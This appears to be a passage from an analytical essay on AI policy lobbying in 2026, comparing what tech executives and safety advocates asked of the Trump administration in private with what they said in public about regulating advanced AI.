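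The best-documented private requests came from chief executives, who asked for less regulation. According to The Information's *Trump Administration Executive Order for New AI Regulator Stalls*, in summer 2026 the administration circulated a draft executive order for an industry body to regulate companies that build the most advanced models. The idea came from Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, and the body would have resembled the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, which regulates American brokers and is funded by them. Constantin (2026), in *Washington's two AI regulator options are both industry-run*, reported that industry would also have run the alternative under consideration.

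Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk and Jensen Huang each spoke to Trump to oppose even this oversight body, according to a Wall Street Journal report relayed in NDTV Profit's *Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg and Jensen Huang Convinced Trump Not To Set*. They argued that it would give more power to OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The administration did not take the proposal further. Gold (2026) reported in *Top AI companies have discussed creating their own standards body* that Anthropic, Google and OpenAI had meanwhile discussed setting up their own standards body.

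The following table sets these requests beside the other private exchanges that someone has disclosed or recalled.

| Who | In private | In public |
|---|---|---|
| Zuckerberg | Opposed an oversight body | Said each company can set a safe pace by itself |
| Huang | Opposed an oversight body | Said no new laws or regulations are needed |
| Musk | Opposed an oversight body | Wrote "Dario is right" about Amodei's call for a slower pace |
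| Amodei | Dinner with Trump, requests unknown | Asked for outside evaluators and regulation |
| Guests at Soares's dinner | Raised a milder fear than their own | Not recorded |
| Members of Congress who praised Soares's book | Praised it | Would not endorse it (as of mid-2025) |

None of the advocates or executives in the table is known to have asked an official for more than they asked for in public. Zuckerberg and Huang took the same position in private and in public. Musk asked for less in private than his public praise for Amodei suggested, though he could consistently fear a race and refuse to let his rivals dominate the regulator. His case shows that a public endorsement of caution may not reflect a person's whole stance. Only the members of Congress sounded bolder in private, and as officials they have voters and party leaders to consider.

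There is even less evidence on the second prediction. Anthropic called for tougher laws in June, after its dispute with the Pentagon, as an advocate that had lost access might. But it was also building much more capable models by then, and Amodei's demands grew again after he had regained access. Six exchanges, most of them known second-hand, are too few to show whether access restrains AI safety advocates.

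Lobbying reports in the United States list clients, subjects and sums of money, but not what the lobbyist asked for. An advocacy group could partly fill this gap by writing down, before each round of meetings, what it thinks governments should do, then publishing that note a few years later with the briefing papers it left with officials.
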